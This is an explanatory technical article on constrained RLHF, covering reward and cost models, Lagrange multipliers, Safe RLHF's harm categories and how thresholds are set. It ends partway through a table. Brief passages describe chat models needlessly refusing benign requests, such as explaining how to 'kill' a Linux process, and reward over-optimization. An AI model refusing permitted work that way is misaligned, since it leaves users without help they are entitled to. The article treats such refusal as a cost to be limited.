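# Constraining several reward and cost models at once in language-model RLHF

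## Reward models, cost models and constraints

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits qualities that people recognise easily but find hard to write down as rules, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe in 2022, and ChatGPT made the method famous. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as now one of several stages of post-training, which turns a network that only continues text into an assistant. In the other main stages, the model learns to imitate sample answers and is trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

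Early RLHF scored every answer with one learned model. Developers now often use several, such as one for helpfulness and others for different kinds of harm, and must decide how to combine the scores. One way is constrained RLHF, which maximises one score while keeping the average of each other score within a limit the developer sets.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Training starts from a pretrained model, a network trained on a large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers until it responds to requests as an assistant would. The resulting model is the reference policy, π_ref. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. Here an action is a whole answer, so π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x.

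Annotators then look at pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one in each pair. From these choices developers fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single number, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links the numbers to the choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a probability of one half of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has a probability of 0.73, and one that leads by two points has 0.88. The reward model is fitted by minimising the average of −log P over all the pairs, so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices the annotators made. The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged, and a reward of 3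 means nothing by itself.

In the last step the model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability towards the answers with high scores. The reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and enough pressure on it lowers true quality while the score still climbs (over-optimization). The usual brake is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference policy. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

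KL(π‖π_ref) = the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers y that π gives

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows large when training puts a lot of probability on answers that the reference policy almost never gave. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, while a small β lets it move further away to increase reward. Most RLHF implementations still use this penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert.

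### Costs and thresholds

A single ranking mixes qualities that can conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer complies and is complete and well organized, while the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. The first is more helpful and the second is safer, so an annotator who can give only one ranking has to decide which quality matters more. Dai and colleagues therefore asked for two rankings and fitted two models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm.

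A cost model is a learned model that scores an answer on something the developer wants to limit, so a higher score is worse. Dai and colleagues fitted theirs with the same Bradley–Terry formula, counting the more harmful answer of each pair as the winner. They also trained it on a safe-or-unsafe label for each answer, which sets a cost of zero at the border between safe and unsafe. Pairwise comparisons alone cannot fix that zero point.

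The simplest way to combine such components is a fixed-weight sum, for instance r₀ − w₁c₁ − w₂c₂, with weights that the developer picks before training. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, list several drawbacks. Finding good weights takes a search over many settings, the best weights depend on how long training lasts, and the total doesn't show which component changed. Another problem is that each weight sets how much reward makes up for one point of harm, and developers seldom have a view on that. They are more likely to have a view on how much harm is acceptable.

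A constraint puts the acceptable level into the problem directly. Write r₀ for the main reward, c₁ to c_N for the costs and d₁ to d_N for their thresholds. The general problem is then:

maximise E[r₀] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), subject to E[cᵢ] ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, N

E is the average over prompts and the policy's answers to them, and the KL term is also averaged over prompts. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, and Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, both study this problem with several constraints, though they write each limit as a floor on a reward. A floor E[r] ≥ b is equivalent to a cap E[−r] ≤ −b, so a developer who wants an average factuality score of at least 2 can use the negative of that score as a cost and cap the average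 at −2. A cap on a reward needs no change of sign.

The limits apply to averages, so a policy can meet its harm limit and still occasionally give a harmful answer, or give most of its harmful answers to a few kinds of prompt. Dai and colleagues first wrote their limit to cover every answer to every prompt, but they judged that reinforcement learning could hardly guarantee this and limited the average instead.

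### Multipliers and the ideal policy

The standard tool for a problem of this kind is the Lagrangian, which moves each constraint into the objective with its own multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = E[r₀] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) − Σᵢ λᵢ(E[cᵢ] − dᵢ)

The solution pairs the policy that maximizes L with the multipliers that minimize it. If a policy exceeds cap i, the bracket is positive and raising λᵢ lowers L without limit, so that policy cannot be the solution. If the policy's average cost is below the cap, the bracket is negative and L is smallest at λᵢ = 0, so the constraint is slack and its term drops out of L. A constraint with a positive multiplier is binding, meaning the average cost equals the cap.

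Training usually alternates between the two sides. The policy takes one or more training steps under the current multipliers, and then each multiplier moves according to how its own constraint is doing:

λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η(E[cᵢ] − dᵢ))

Here η is a step size, and the average cost is estimated from recent answers. The multiplier rises when the cost exceeds its threshold, so the next round of training penalises that cost more heavily. It falls when the cost is below the threshold, but never below zero. This rule is common in constrained reinforcement learning, and *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) applies it outside language models. If a constraint requires an exact value instead of setting a limit, the multiplier can also be negative.

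For the policy's side it helps to regroup the terms:

L(π, λ) = E[r₀ − Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + Σᵢ λᵢdᵢ

The last sum does not depend on the policy, so while the multipliers are fixed, training the policy is ordinary RLHF on one composite reward, the fixed-weight sum r₀ − Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this identity to justify keeping the weights fixed throughout training. However, Huang and colleagues point out that an arbitrary choice of multipliers may not lead to the solution of the constrained problem. Some particular choice does, and the update rule searches for it.

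For any given multipliers, the best policy has a closed form:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r₀(x, y) − Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ(x, y)) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. For a single prompt with composite reward s(y), moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the objective at its maximum, so s(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives the formula, which raises or lowers each answer's reference probability by a factor that depends on its composite reward. With β = 1, one extra point of composite reward multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.72.

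Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that, with one cost, the average cost under this policy never rises as the multiplier λ increases. A one-dimensional search can therefore find the multiplier. If the cap already holds at λ = 0, λ stays there; otherwise it increases until the average cost equals the cap. With several costs, changing one multiplier can change the value another needs.

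The method also needs feasible thresholds, meaning that at least one policy can meet them all at once. Huang and colleagues assume slightly more, that some policy meets every constraint by a margin. If no policy can meet all the thresholds, the multipliers do not converge.

A real network only approximates π_λ, because the formula gives the best choice among all possible distributions over answers, and a network with finitely many parameters can reach only some of them. Li and colleagues add that the search over parameters is not convex, unlike the search over distributions, so training may stop short of the best policy the network can reach. For this reason, methods that compute the multipliers without iterating do not reach the optimum for the network itself, according to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*. The formula is still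 a good guide to the direction in which each multiplier pushes.

### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers: A is detailed but dangerous, B is careful and still useful, and C is a refusal. Refusal has its own cost because it can be a mistake. Lambert recalls 2023 chat models that declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, and β is 1.

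| Answer | Reward | Harm cost | Refusal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, detailed but dangerous | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B, careful | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C, refusal | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With no constraint, the formula weights the answers by exp(3), exp(2) and exp(1), which are 20.09, 7.39 and 2.72. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only A is harmful, so the average harm equals the probability of A, 0.665.

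If the average harm is capped at 0.10 and refusals are not limited, the weight of A becomes exp(3 − λ_harm) and the weights of B and C don't change. The average harm equals the cap when A's weight is one ninth of the combined weight of B and C, so exp(3 − λ_harm) = 10.11/9 = 1.12 and λ_harm = 2.88. The table shows the policy at this multiplier and at some smaller ones.

| λ_harm | A, dangerous | B, careful | C, refusal |
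|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 0.212 | 0.576 | 0.212 |
| 2.88 | 0.100 | 0.658 | 0.242 |

The update rule converges to the values in the last row. Starting from zero with a step size of 1, and with the ideal policy recomputed each time, the multiplier rises to 0.57, then 1.00, then 1.32, and continues in ever smaller steps towards 2.88. With a cap of zero, the multiplier would grow without bound, because exp(3 − λ) is always positive.

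A developer who uses a fixed weight on harm has to guess its value. A weight of 1 leaves average harm at 0.42 and a weight of 2 leaves it at 0.21, about four times and twice the target of 0.10. A weight of 2.88 meets the target, but only in this setting. If β rises from 1 to 2, harm at that weight rises to 0.195, whereas under the cap the multiplier would rise to 4.45 and keep harm at 0.10.

The cap lowers the average reward from 2.58 to 1.86. Most of the probability that A loses goes to B, the careful answer, but some goes to C, the refusal, whose probability rises from 0.090 to 0.242. C gains because the multiplier on harm doesn't change the odds between B and C, which stay at the 2.72 to 1 set by the reward model.

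## Deciding which harms and qualities get their own constraint

The three-answer example has one cost for harm and one for refusal, but harm ranges from insults to leaked personal data to instructions for weapons. A developer can combine all of these into one cost with one threshold, or give some of them separate costs and thresholds. *Safe RLHF*, which Dai and colleagues describe as the first method to combine constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF, used a single merged cost in 2023, and many later papers start from its formulation.

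### How Safe RLHF merged 14 kinds of harm

For each prompt Dai and colleagues collected three to six different answers and formed every possible pair, so one prompt gave between 3 and 15 pairs. Annotators began by marking each answer safe or unsafe with a list of 14 categories in hand:

- hate speech and offensive language
- discrimination and stereotypes
- violence and incitement
- financial and property crime
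- privacy violations
- drugs, weapons and banned substances
- unethical behaviour without violence, such as cheating
- sexually explicit content
- controversial topics and politics
- misinformation about ethics, law and safety
- terrorism and organised crime
- self-harm
- animal abuse
- child abuse

An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of the 14.

When annotators ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately, as in Safe RLHF, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall ranking. The researchers' approval rate in spot checks also fell from at least 90% to below 80% under the single ranking. A policy trained on the single rankings became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF.

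The team's single cost model gives one number for all 14 categories. Write σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and let s be +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful answer, the loss adds one comparison term and two label terms:

−log σ(c(y₁) − c(y₂)) − log σ(s₁·c(y₁)) − log σ(s₂·c(y₂))

Suppose y₁ is unsafe and scores 1.5, while y₂ is safe and scores −0.5. The comparison term is 0.13 and the two label terms are 0.20 and 0.47, for a total of 0.80. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the comparison term unchanged but raises the safe answer's label term from 0.47 to 9.50, so the label terms keep the zero point fixed.

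The comparison term matters too. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with the output of a plain safety classifier, which learns from labels but not rankings, training reduced harm much less.

They started from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction examples, and ran the procedure three times. In each round, they collected and labelled new answers, trained a new reward model and cost model, and then trained the policy under the cost constraint. From the second round on, they also red-teamed the current model, attacking it to find prompts that still drew harmful answers, and added those prompts to the data.

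On the evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53.08% of the starting model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human judges also compared the models' answers directly, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings. The final model gained 364 points on helpfulness and 238 on harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons with the starting model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

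Both improvements are large, and they start from a model that had little safety training. But the 2.45% rate covers the whole evaluation set. If the prompts were spread evenly over the 14 categories, the model could have that rate while giving harmful answers to 34% of prompts in one category and to none in the other 13.

### Errors in the cost model

The cost models make a fair number of mistakes. The first round's model classified 95.62% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe. Accuracy was 84.54% and 85.88% in the next two rounds, whose data included the red-team prompts. The team trained a further cost model for evaluation, using balanced data from all three rounds. It got 85.83% of the safety labels right and identified the more harmful answer in a pair 70.44% of the time.

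These accuracies cover all 14 categories together, so they could hide poor accuracy in one category. If privacy made up 5% of the test answers and the model guessed at random on them, its overall accuracy would drop by less than two points.

A learned score can also respond to the wrong features of a text. If the cost model reacts to alarming words, it will treat an explanation of how to "kill" a Linux process as violent, and if it relies on tone, it may pass a politely worded fraud script. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses semantic grounding, which ties safety scores to what a text means. This would help whether harms share one cost or have separate ones. Separate costs make it easier to find out which category is scored badly, but they don't fix the scoring.

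### What a merged cost can hide

Suppose half of the training prompts concern privacy and half concern violence. The cost model gives the policy's answers an average of +0.6 on the privacy prompts and −1.0 on the violence prompts, so the overall average is −0.2, which satisfies a cap of 0. The multiplier falls, and training puts less weight on reducing cost even though the typical answer to a privacy prompt is still scored as unsafe. The problem grows as the failing category gets rarer. If only one prompt in ten concerned privacy and the rest still averaged −1.0, the average cost on the privacy prompts could rise to +9 before the policy broke the cap.

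The labelling rule in Safe RLHF doesn't prevent this. Under that rule, a single breach makes an answer unsafe, so avoiding violence can't make up for a privacy breach in the same answer. But the constraint averages over all answers, so a very safe answer to one prompt can offset an unsafe answer to another.

Tightening the cap to −0.5 may not help much either, since training lowers the cost wherever that sacrifices the least reward, which could again be on violence. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, found a similar pattern when they trained a small model to rank search results under a constraint on relevance. Stricter limits on the average left the largest violations about as large as before. Raising a fixed penalty reduced the average violation and some moderate ones, but large ones persisted.

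Merging also loses information when the signals are harm and refusal. Suppose the developer of the three-answer model tolerates an average harm of 0.10 and a refusal rate of 0.20. Adding the two costs and capping the sum at 0.30 leads to a different policy than capping each one separately.

| Constraint | Multipliers | A, dangerous | B, careful | C, refusal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
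| Harm + refusal at most 0.30 | 1.97 for the sum | 0.264 | 0.700 | 0.036 | 2.23 |
| Harm at most 0.10, refusal at most 0.20 | 2.95 for harm, 0.25 for refusal | 0.100 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 1.90 |

Both policies give the careful answer a probability of 0.70. Under the merged cap, training can divide the remaining 0.30 freely, and the dangerous answer gets nearly nine tenths of it because it has the higher reward. Average harm is then more than twice the level the developer wanted. The merged policy also has the higher average reward, so a developer who looked only at the reward and the total cost would prefer it.

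### Formulations that keep signals apart

Li, Ju and Shroff divide the objectives into two sets. Training maximises a weighted sum of the first set, subject to a minimum level for each objective in the second. A developer might put helpfulness and style in the weighted set, where some trade-off between them is acceptable, and harmlessness and factual accuracy in the constrained set.

*L3Ms* (2024) also sets a separate minimum for the policy's average score on each preference reward. Its objective is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which measures how well the model reproduces sample answers, rather than a main reward. The model therefore learns the task and learns to meet the minimums in one stage of training.

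On safety, Hounie and colleagues point to two extensions of the Safe RLHF problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues allow several costs at once. In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) set one constraint for each harm category. They argue that most methods of this type reduce safety to one number and apply it equally to every pair of answers, and that the resulting models look safe on average but remain relatively unsafe in a minority of categories.

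Their algorithm builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Each harm category has a safety margin, which in methods like this is the lead the preferred answer must have over the rejected one during training. The margin tightens for a category in which the model still gives unsafe answers, much as a multiplier rises while its constraint is violated.

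A developer can also divide the prompts instead of the harms. With one cost model c and prompt groups G₁ to G_K, the constraints become:

E[c | x in G_k] ≤ d_k for k = 1, …, K

In the privacy and violence example, a cap of 0 on each group exposes the failure. The violence constraint is slack at −1.0, but the privacy constraint is violated at +0.6, so the privacy multiplier rises and the penalty increases only on privacy prompts. This method needs a category for each prompt but no additional cost model. However, it doesn't correct the cost model's errors on privacy, and it can't give a rare harm its own limit if that harm occurs across all kinds of prompt.

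Hounie and colleagues take this idea to its limit and set constraints for every training example, each with its own multiplier. For safety, they require the probability of refusal to be above a floor on each unsafe prompt and below a cap on each safe one. Their model, based on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, refused all the held-out harmful prompts, and its score on a helpfulness benchmark fell by 5%. Average constraints and the other methods they compared lowered the score by 9% at the same refusal rate. The result comes from supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF, but it is direct evidence that averaging over unlike prompts reduces helpfulness as well as safety.

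The same study trains a model to choose, for each query, between calling a tool, asking a follow-up question, reporting that the needed tool is missing, and answering directly. Four constraints set a floor on the probability of the correct behaviour and a cap on each of the three wrong ones. With average constraints, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model got better at recognising that it lacked a tool but worse at asking follow-up questions. Constraints on each example improved both more evenly. Here too the training was supervised and the test was multiple choice, so the experiment covers only a single decision about tools. An agent trained under several costs would have to keep within its limits over a long series of actions.

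Another option is to keep a single reward but change how it combines the scores. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) scores each answer for safety, utility and honesty. The reward puts safety first on harmful prompts and uses the minimum of the scores on harmless ones, so that a needless refusal can't earn a high reward just for being safe.

The counterpart for costs is to cap the average of each answer's largest cost. If that average is at most 0, every cost also averages at most 0, because no cost can exceed the largest. This is stricter than capping each cost separately. Suppose half of the answers have a privacy cost of +1 and a violence cost of −1, and the other half have the reverse. Each cost averages 0, which meets separate caps of 0, but the largest cost is always 1. A single cap also gives every category the same threshold.

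### When to split a signal

The clearest reason to give two harms separate constraints is that the developer tolerates different amounts of each. In the list of 14 categories, many developers would accept an occasional contentious answer about politics but no content that promotes child abuse, and one cap can't set both limits. The tolerance may depend more on severity than on topic. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) label the answers in their PKU-SafeRLHF dataset with 19 harm categories and three levels of severity, from minor to severe. A developer who cares mostly about severity could use three costs instead of 19.

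Costs that conflict are another reason for separate constraints. If lowering one cost raises another, a merged score can improve while one of the two gets worse, as with harm and refusal in the three-answer example. A short trial run that puts weight on only one category will usually show this conflict. When two costs rise and fall together, a cap on one may already control the other, in which case a second constraint does little.

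Splitting also requires enough labels in each category. The PKU-SafeRLHF data contain 265,000 question-and-answer pairs. If spread evenly, that is about 14,000 for each of the 19 categories, and about 4,600 for each combination of category and severity. Real data are seldom even, and the safe answers don't help teach a cost model what a harmful answer looks like in each category. The test set needs enough examples as well. If a cost model catches 85% of the harmful answers in a category, a test with 100 such answers measures that rate with a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. With only 25 answers, the standard error is 7.1 points, which makes it hard to tell a good cost model from a mediocre one.

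Finally, some model must be able to tell the categories apart. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra* (2026) scores texts for each category with little compute, although it uses the scores to steer a finished model's answers rather than for constrained training. For each category, the method collects safe and unsafe examples, records the language model's internal activations on them, and averages each group. A new text's risk margin is how much closer its activations are to the unsafe average than to the safe one. The method then uses held-out examples to set two cut-offs for each category, one near the top of the safe margins and the other near the bottom of the unsafe ones.

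A developer could use the same calculation before training any cost model. If the safe and unsafe margins in a category overlap heavily, the category is probably too vague or its labels too noisy for a constraint of its own. If two categories have nearly the same safe and unsafe averages, separate cost models for them would probably learn the same thing. Neither check is conclusive, because a full cost model can pick up differences that an average of activations misses.

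### The price of splitting

Each additional cost may need another model, and memory is a concern even with a single cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) criticizes the memory needs of earlier methods that train three models and proposes a method that trains two. The first model learns from the helpfulness comparisons with standard DPO, and the second trains under the constraint, using reward information from the first.

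In Safe RLHF, the policy, the frozen reference policy, the reward model and the cost model each have 7 billion parameters, for a total of 28 billion, not counting the networks that the reinforcement-learning algorithm uses to estimate future reward and cost. Replacing the single cost model with one for each of the 14 categories would raise the total to 119 billion. One network with 14 outputs avoids most of that increase, but categories with few labels then share parameters with categories that have many more.

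Labelling costs are harder to reduce. If annotators ranked every pair for each category as well as for helpfulness, they would give 15 rankings per pair instead of 2, and Dai and colleagues already call the financial cost of their annotation and training substantial. Their annotators had to consider all 14 categories to decide whether an answer was safe, so recording each decision instead would give 14 safe-or-unsafe labels for little extra work. But these labels would supply only the label part of the loss, and the plain safety classifier that Dai and colleagues trained without rankings did much worse as a cost signal.

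Each constraint also adds a threshold to choose and a multiplier to adjust using an estimate of the average cost. That estimate is noisy for rare categories. If 2% of prompts concern privacy, a batch of 64 prompts contains 1.3 of them on average, and 27% of batches contain none. The developer can average over many batches, which makes the multiplier slower to react, or include more privacy prompts and correct for the change in the mix.

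These drawbacks are a reason to start with few constraints and add more where measurements show a need. A developer can train with one cost model for all harms and another for refusals, then measure the rate of harmful answers in each category on a test set. This requires labelling the test set but no new cost models. If the rate is 2% overall and 20% for privacy, privacy is the category to give its own constraint.

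## Setting a threshold for each constraint

For each constrained harm, the developer has to choose how much to accept and express that limit as a number on the scale of a learned score. This is easy in the three-answer example, where harm is either 0 or 1, so a cap of 0.10 allows one dangerous answer in ten. But a real cost model outputs scores such as −2.7 or 4.1, and whether −2.7 is acceptable depends on where zero falls on that model's scale.

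### Why a threshold needs a fixed zero

Adding the same number to every score changes no Bradley–Terry prediction, and neither does adding a different amount for each prompt, because every comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. If b(x) is any function of the prompt, then

(c(x, y₁) + b(x)) − (c(x, y₂) + b(x)) = c(x, y₁) − c(x, y₂)

and no set of comparisons can tell the cost c from the cost c + b. The average cost does change, by the average of b over the prompts. Two cost models trained on the same comparisons can thus agree about every pair of answers and disagree about whether a policy meets its cap.

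The offset b(x) doesn't affect the ideal policy under a fixed-weight sum, because it is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Under a constraint it can change the policy, because the multiplier depends on the average cost. If the harm cost of all three answers in the example falls by 0.2, A has a cost of 0.8 and the other two have a cost of −0.2. A cap of 0.10 then allows the probability of A to reach 0.30, and the multiplier settles at 1.53 instead of 2.88. If the costs rise by 0.2 instead, every answer has a cost of at least 0.2, so no policy can meet the cap.

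A few signals have a natural zero. One is the entropy of a model's answers, which measures their diversity and is zero when the model always gives the same answer. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) suggests setting a minimum entropy. Scores learned from comparisons have no natural zero, so setting their thresholds requires outside information.

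### Labels, baselines and rates

In Safe RLHF, the safe-or-unsafe labels that set the zero point of the cost scale also let a developer convert a cost into a probability. Dai and colleagues treat each label as a comparison with a virtual answer on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is 0, so the model's probability that an answer with cost c is unsafe is σ(c). That probability is 0.5 at a cost of 0 and 0.047 at a cost of −3. The paper capped the average cost at 0 in the first round of training and at −3 in the second and third.

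The two −3s may not be equivalent, because each round had a new cost model, and both the zero point and the scale can shift between models. From the second round on, the team added a small penalty on large scores when fitting the cost model, which pulls all scores towards zero.

Very safe answers can offset unsafe ones, so an average cost of −3 also doesn't mean that 4.7% of answers are unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measures both the average cost and the share of safe answers, using the first-round cost model that Dai and colleagues released. SACPO in the table is Wachi and colleagues' method, which trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other.

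| Policy | Average cost | Answers costing 0 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B before training | 6.24 | 44.0% |
| Alpaca-7B after SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% |
| Alpaca-7B after Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% |
| Llama3.2-3B after Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% |

All three trained policies have an average cost far below a cap of 0, yet 9% to 23% of their answers are on the unsafe side. Peng and colleagues propose replacing each cost with its positive part, max(c, 0), so that a very safe answer can't make up for an unsafe one. Their method raised the share of safe answers to 96.1% for Alpaca-7B and 91.5% for the Llama model. Because the positive part can't average below 0, no policy can get strictly below a cap of 0, which the usual theory of multipliers requires. Peng and colleagues use a penalty weight that only rises, up to a maximum. Chittepu and colleagues mention another alternative, RAD, which constrains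 the whole distribution of costs instead of its average.

When only comparisons are available, a developer can measure the threshold from the reference policy. Huang and colleagues require that

E[g] under π − E[g] under π_ref ≥ b

for each safety score g, where higher is safer and b is the margin of improvement. A prompt-dependent constant enters both averages and cancels. In the shifted example above, the reference policy's average harm is 0.133 instead of 0.333. Requiring a drop of 0.233 from either figure leads to the same policy, with A at 0.10.

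Huang and colleagues tried eight margins from −1.4 to 5.4, where a negative margin lets the policy become less safe than the reference. For each margin, they computed the multiplier from stored answers (128 for each of 1,000 prompts) and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The measured safety improvements were close to the margins. The experiment had only one constraint, and they used the same safety model to set the margins and score the results.

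The weakness of a relative threshold is that it depends on the reference policy. If the reference is a model such as Alpaca-7B, which often gave harmful answers, a policy can beat it by a wide margin and still be unfit for use. A margin of 2.8 points is also no easier to interpret than a cost of −2.7.

A cap on a violation rate is the easiest to interpret. *BSO* (2026) labels each answer 1 if it is unsafe and 0 otherwise, so the average label is the share of unsafe answers. The method subtracts a constant C from the reward of every unsafe answer rather than capping that share, which falls toward zero as C grows. In the three-answer example, C = 5 leaves A with a probability of 0.013. A very large C may be enough for a developer who tolerates no unsafe answers, but a tolerance of 5% or 10% needs a cap and a multiplier.

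Rates ignore severity, however, because a tasteless joke and instructions for a weapon both get a label of 1. During training a classifier has to supply the labels, so its errors change the effective threshold. If the classifier catches 85% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, it measures a true rate of 10% as 13% and a true rate of 1% as 5.8%. The policy then can't meet a 1% cap on the measured rate unless it also avoids the safe answers that the classifier wrongly flags.

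### A floor set as a share of the available gain

The most detailed recent treatment of thresholds for learned rewards is by Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*. They consider a developer with two groups of annotators who wants to serve one group as well as possible while guaranteeing a minimum to the other, protected group. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards behind the two groups' choices, the problem is:

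maximise E[r₁] − β·KL(π‖π_ref), subject to E[r₂] ≥ J_min

The same mathematics applies when one group of annotators judges two qualities, such as safety and helpfulness. The developer has only a fixed batch of comparisons. Latham and Moharrami point out that J_min has no meaning until someone fixes the zero of r₂, and that a threshold relative to the reference policy avoids this problem but is a different constraint. Their guarantee covers the average over a given set of prompts, but not single prompts, single answers or a changed mix of prompts.

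The method first fits a reward model to each group's choices. It then finds the floor's multiplier with a one-dimensional search over a range certain to contain the best value.

This makes the estimated r₂ reach the floor, but the true r₂ can still fall short. If the estimate is within ε of the truth for every prompt and answer, any policy's true average is at least its estimated average minus ε, so a floor of J_min + ε on the estimate guarantees a true average of at least J_min. Latham and Moharrami derive such an ε, which holds with a probability the developer chooses, from the number and variety of the comparisons. It is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as many.

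The cautious version of their algorithm first looks for a policy that meets the raised floor. With one constraint and a finite list of answers, it only needs to check the policy that always picks the answer with the highest estimated r₂, since no policy has a higher average. If that policy doesn't meet the floor, the algorithm stops without returning one. Otherwise it repeatedly halves an interval of multipliers, always keeping the end at which the raised floor holds.

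The margin lowers the average reward. If the harm score in the three-answer example can be wrong by 0.02, the cap on measured harm drops from 0.10 to 0.08, the multiplier rises from 2.88 to 3.13, and the average reward falls from 1.86 to 1.83. If the error can reach 0.12, the tightened cap is negative and no policy can meet it, even though the original cap is easy to meet. Fixing this requires more data or a better cost model.

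Latham and Moharrami tested the search on the PKU-SafeRLHF data, using about 74,000 comparisons for training and 7,000 for testing. They turned each prompt and answer into 768 numbers with a ready-made text encoder and fitted two linear models, one for safety and one for helpfulness. They used safety as the main reward and set a minimum for helpfulness, reversing the roles in Safe RLHF.

The reference policy had an average helpfulness score of −0.887, and always choosing the answer that the learned model scores as more helpful would give about −0.545. The helpfulness floor is −0.647, which is 70% of the way from the first score to the second. Adding a prompt-dependent constant to the scores would shift all three numbers equally, so this method needs no fixed zero point as long as the prompts stay the same.

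| | Reference policy, training data | Trained policy, training data | Trained policy, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | −1.900 | −1.603 | −1.604 |
| Helpfulness score | −0.887 | −0.648 | −0.629 |
| Estimated violation of the floor | 0.239 | 0.0006 | 0.0000 |

The policy reached the floor almost exactly, and the safety score also rose. The result is weak evidence about language models, though, because no model generated new text. Each prompt had just two candidate answers, both from the dataset, and the "policy" only assigned probabilities to them. The reference probabilities came from Alpaca-7B's length-adjusted likelihoods for the two answers, which aren't how often it would generate them.

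The scores also all come from learned models. The same helpfulness model set the floor, steered the policy and scored the result, so the tiny violation shows that the search for the multiplier worked, but not whether people would find the answers more helpful. The experiment also left out the safety margin. Latham and Moharrami did run a simulation with known true rewards, using 100 prompts and 10 answers to each. In it, the true violation and the lost reward both fell close to zero as the number of comparisons grew to 3,000.

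The error bound is harder to apply to real systems because it assumes that the true reward is a linear function of known features. Latham and Moharrami warn that it doesn't automatically cover reward models that are trained neural networks. A developer with such a model would have to estimate the error from held-out human labels instead, and would lose the formal guarantee.

### Thresholds that one policy can meet together

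A floor at 70% of the available gain is always feasible by itself, because the policy that defines 100% of the gain meets it. Several constraints may not be feasible together even if each is feasible alone, since the policy with the least harm and the policy with the fewest refusals are usually different. Latham and Moharrami, like Huang and colleagues, therefore require a single policy that meets every threshold by some margin.

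Feasibility can be a minor concern when there is only one safety constraint. Wachi and colleagues remark that a safe enough policy is easy to find if usefulness doesn't count, since the model can refuse whatever looks risky. This no longer works once the developer also caps refusals.

Suppose that in the running example a share q of the prompts has no careful answer. For these prompts only A, the dangerous answer, and C, the refusal, exist. Either way the answer costs 1, in harm or in refusal, so

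average harm + average refusal ≥ q

for every possible policy. If both caps are 0.10, the two averages can add up to at most 0.20, and the thresholds are infeasible once q exceeds 0.20. Below that point a good policy gives B wherever it exists and splits the other prompts evenly between A and C. Both averages are then q/2, which leaves a margin of 0.10 − q/2 under each cap. The table shows the multipliers that the ideal policy needs with β = 1, when the reference policy gives all available answers equal probability.

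| Share q without a careful answer | Largest margin under both caps | λ_harm | λ_refusal |
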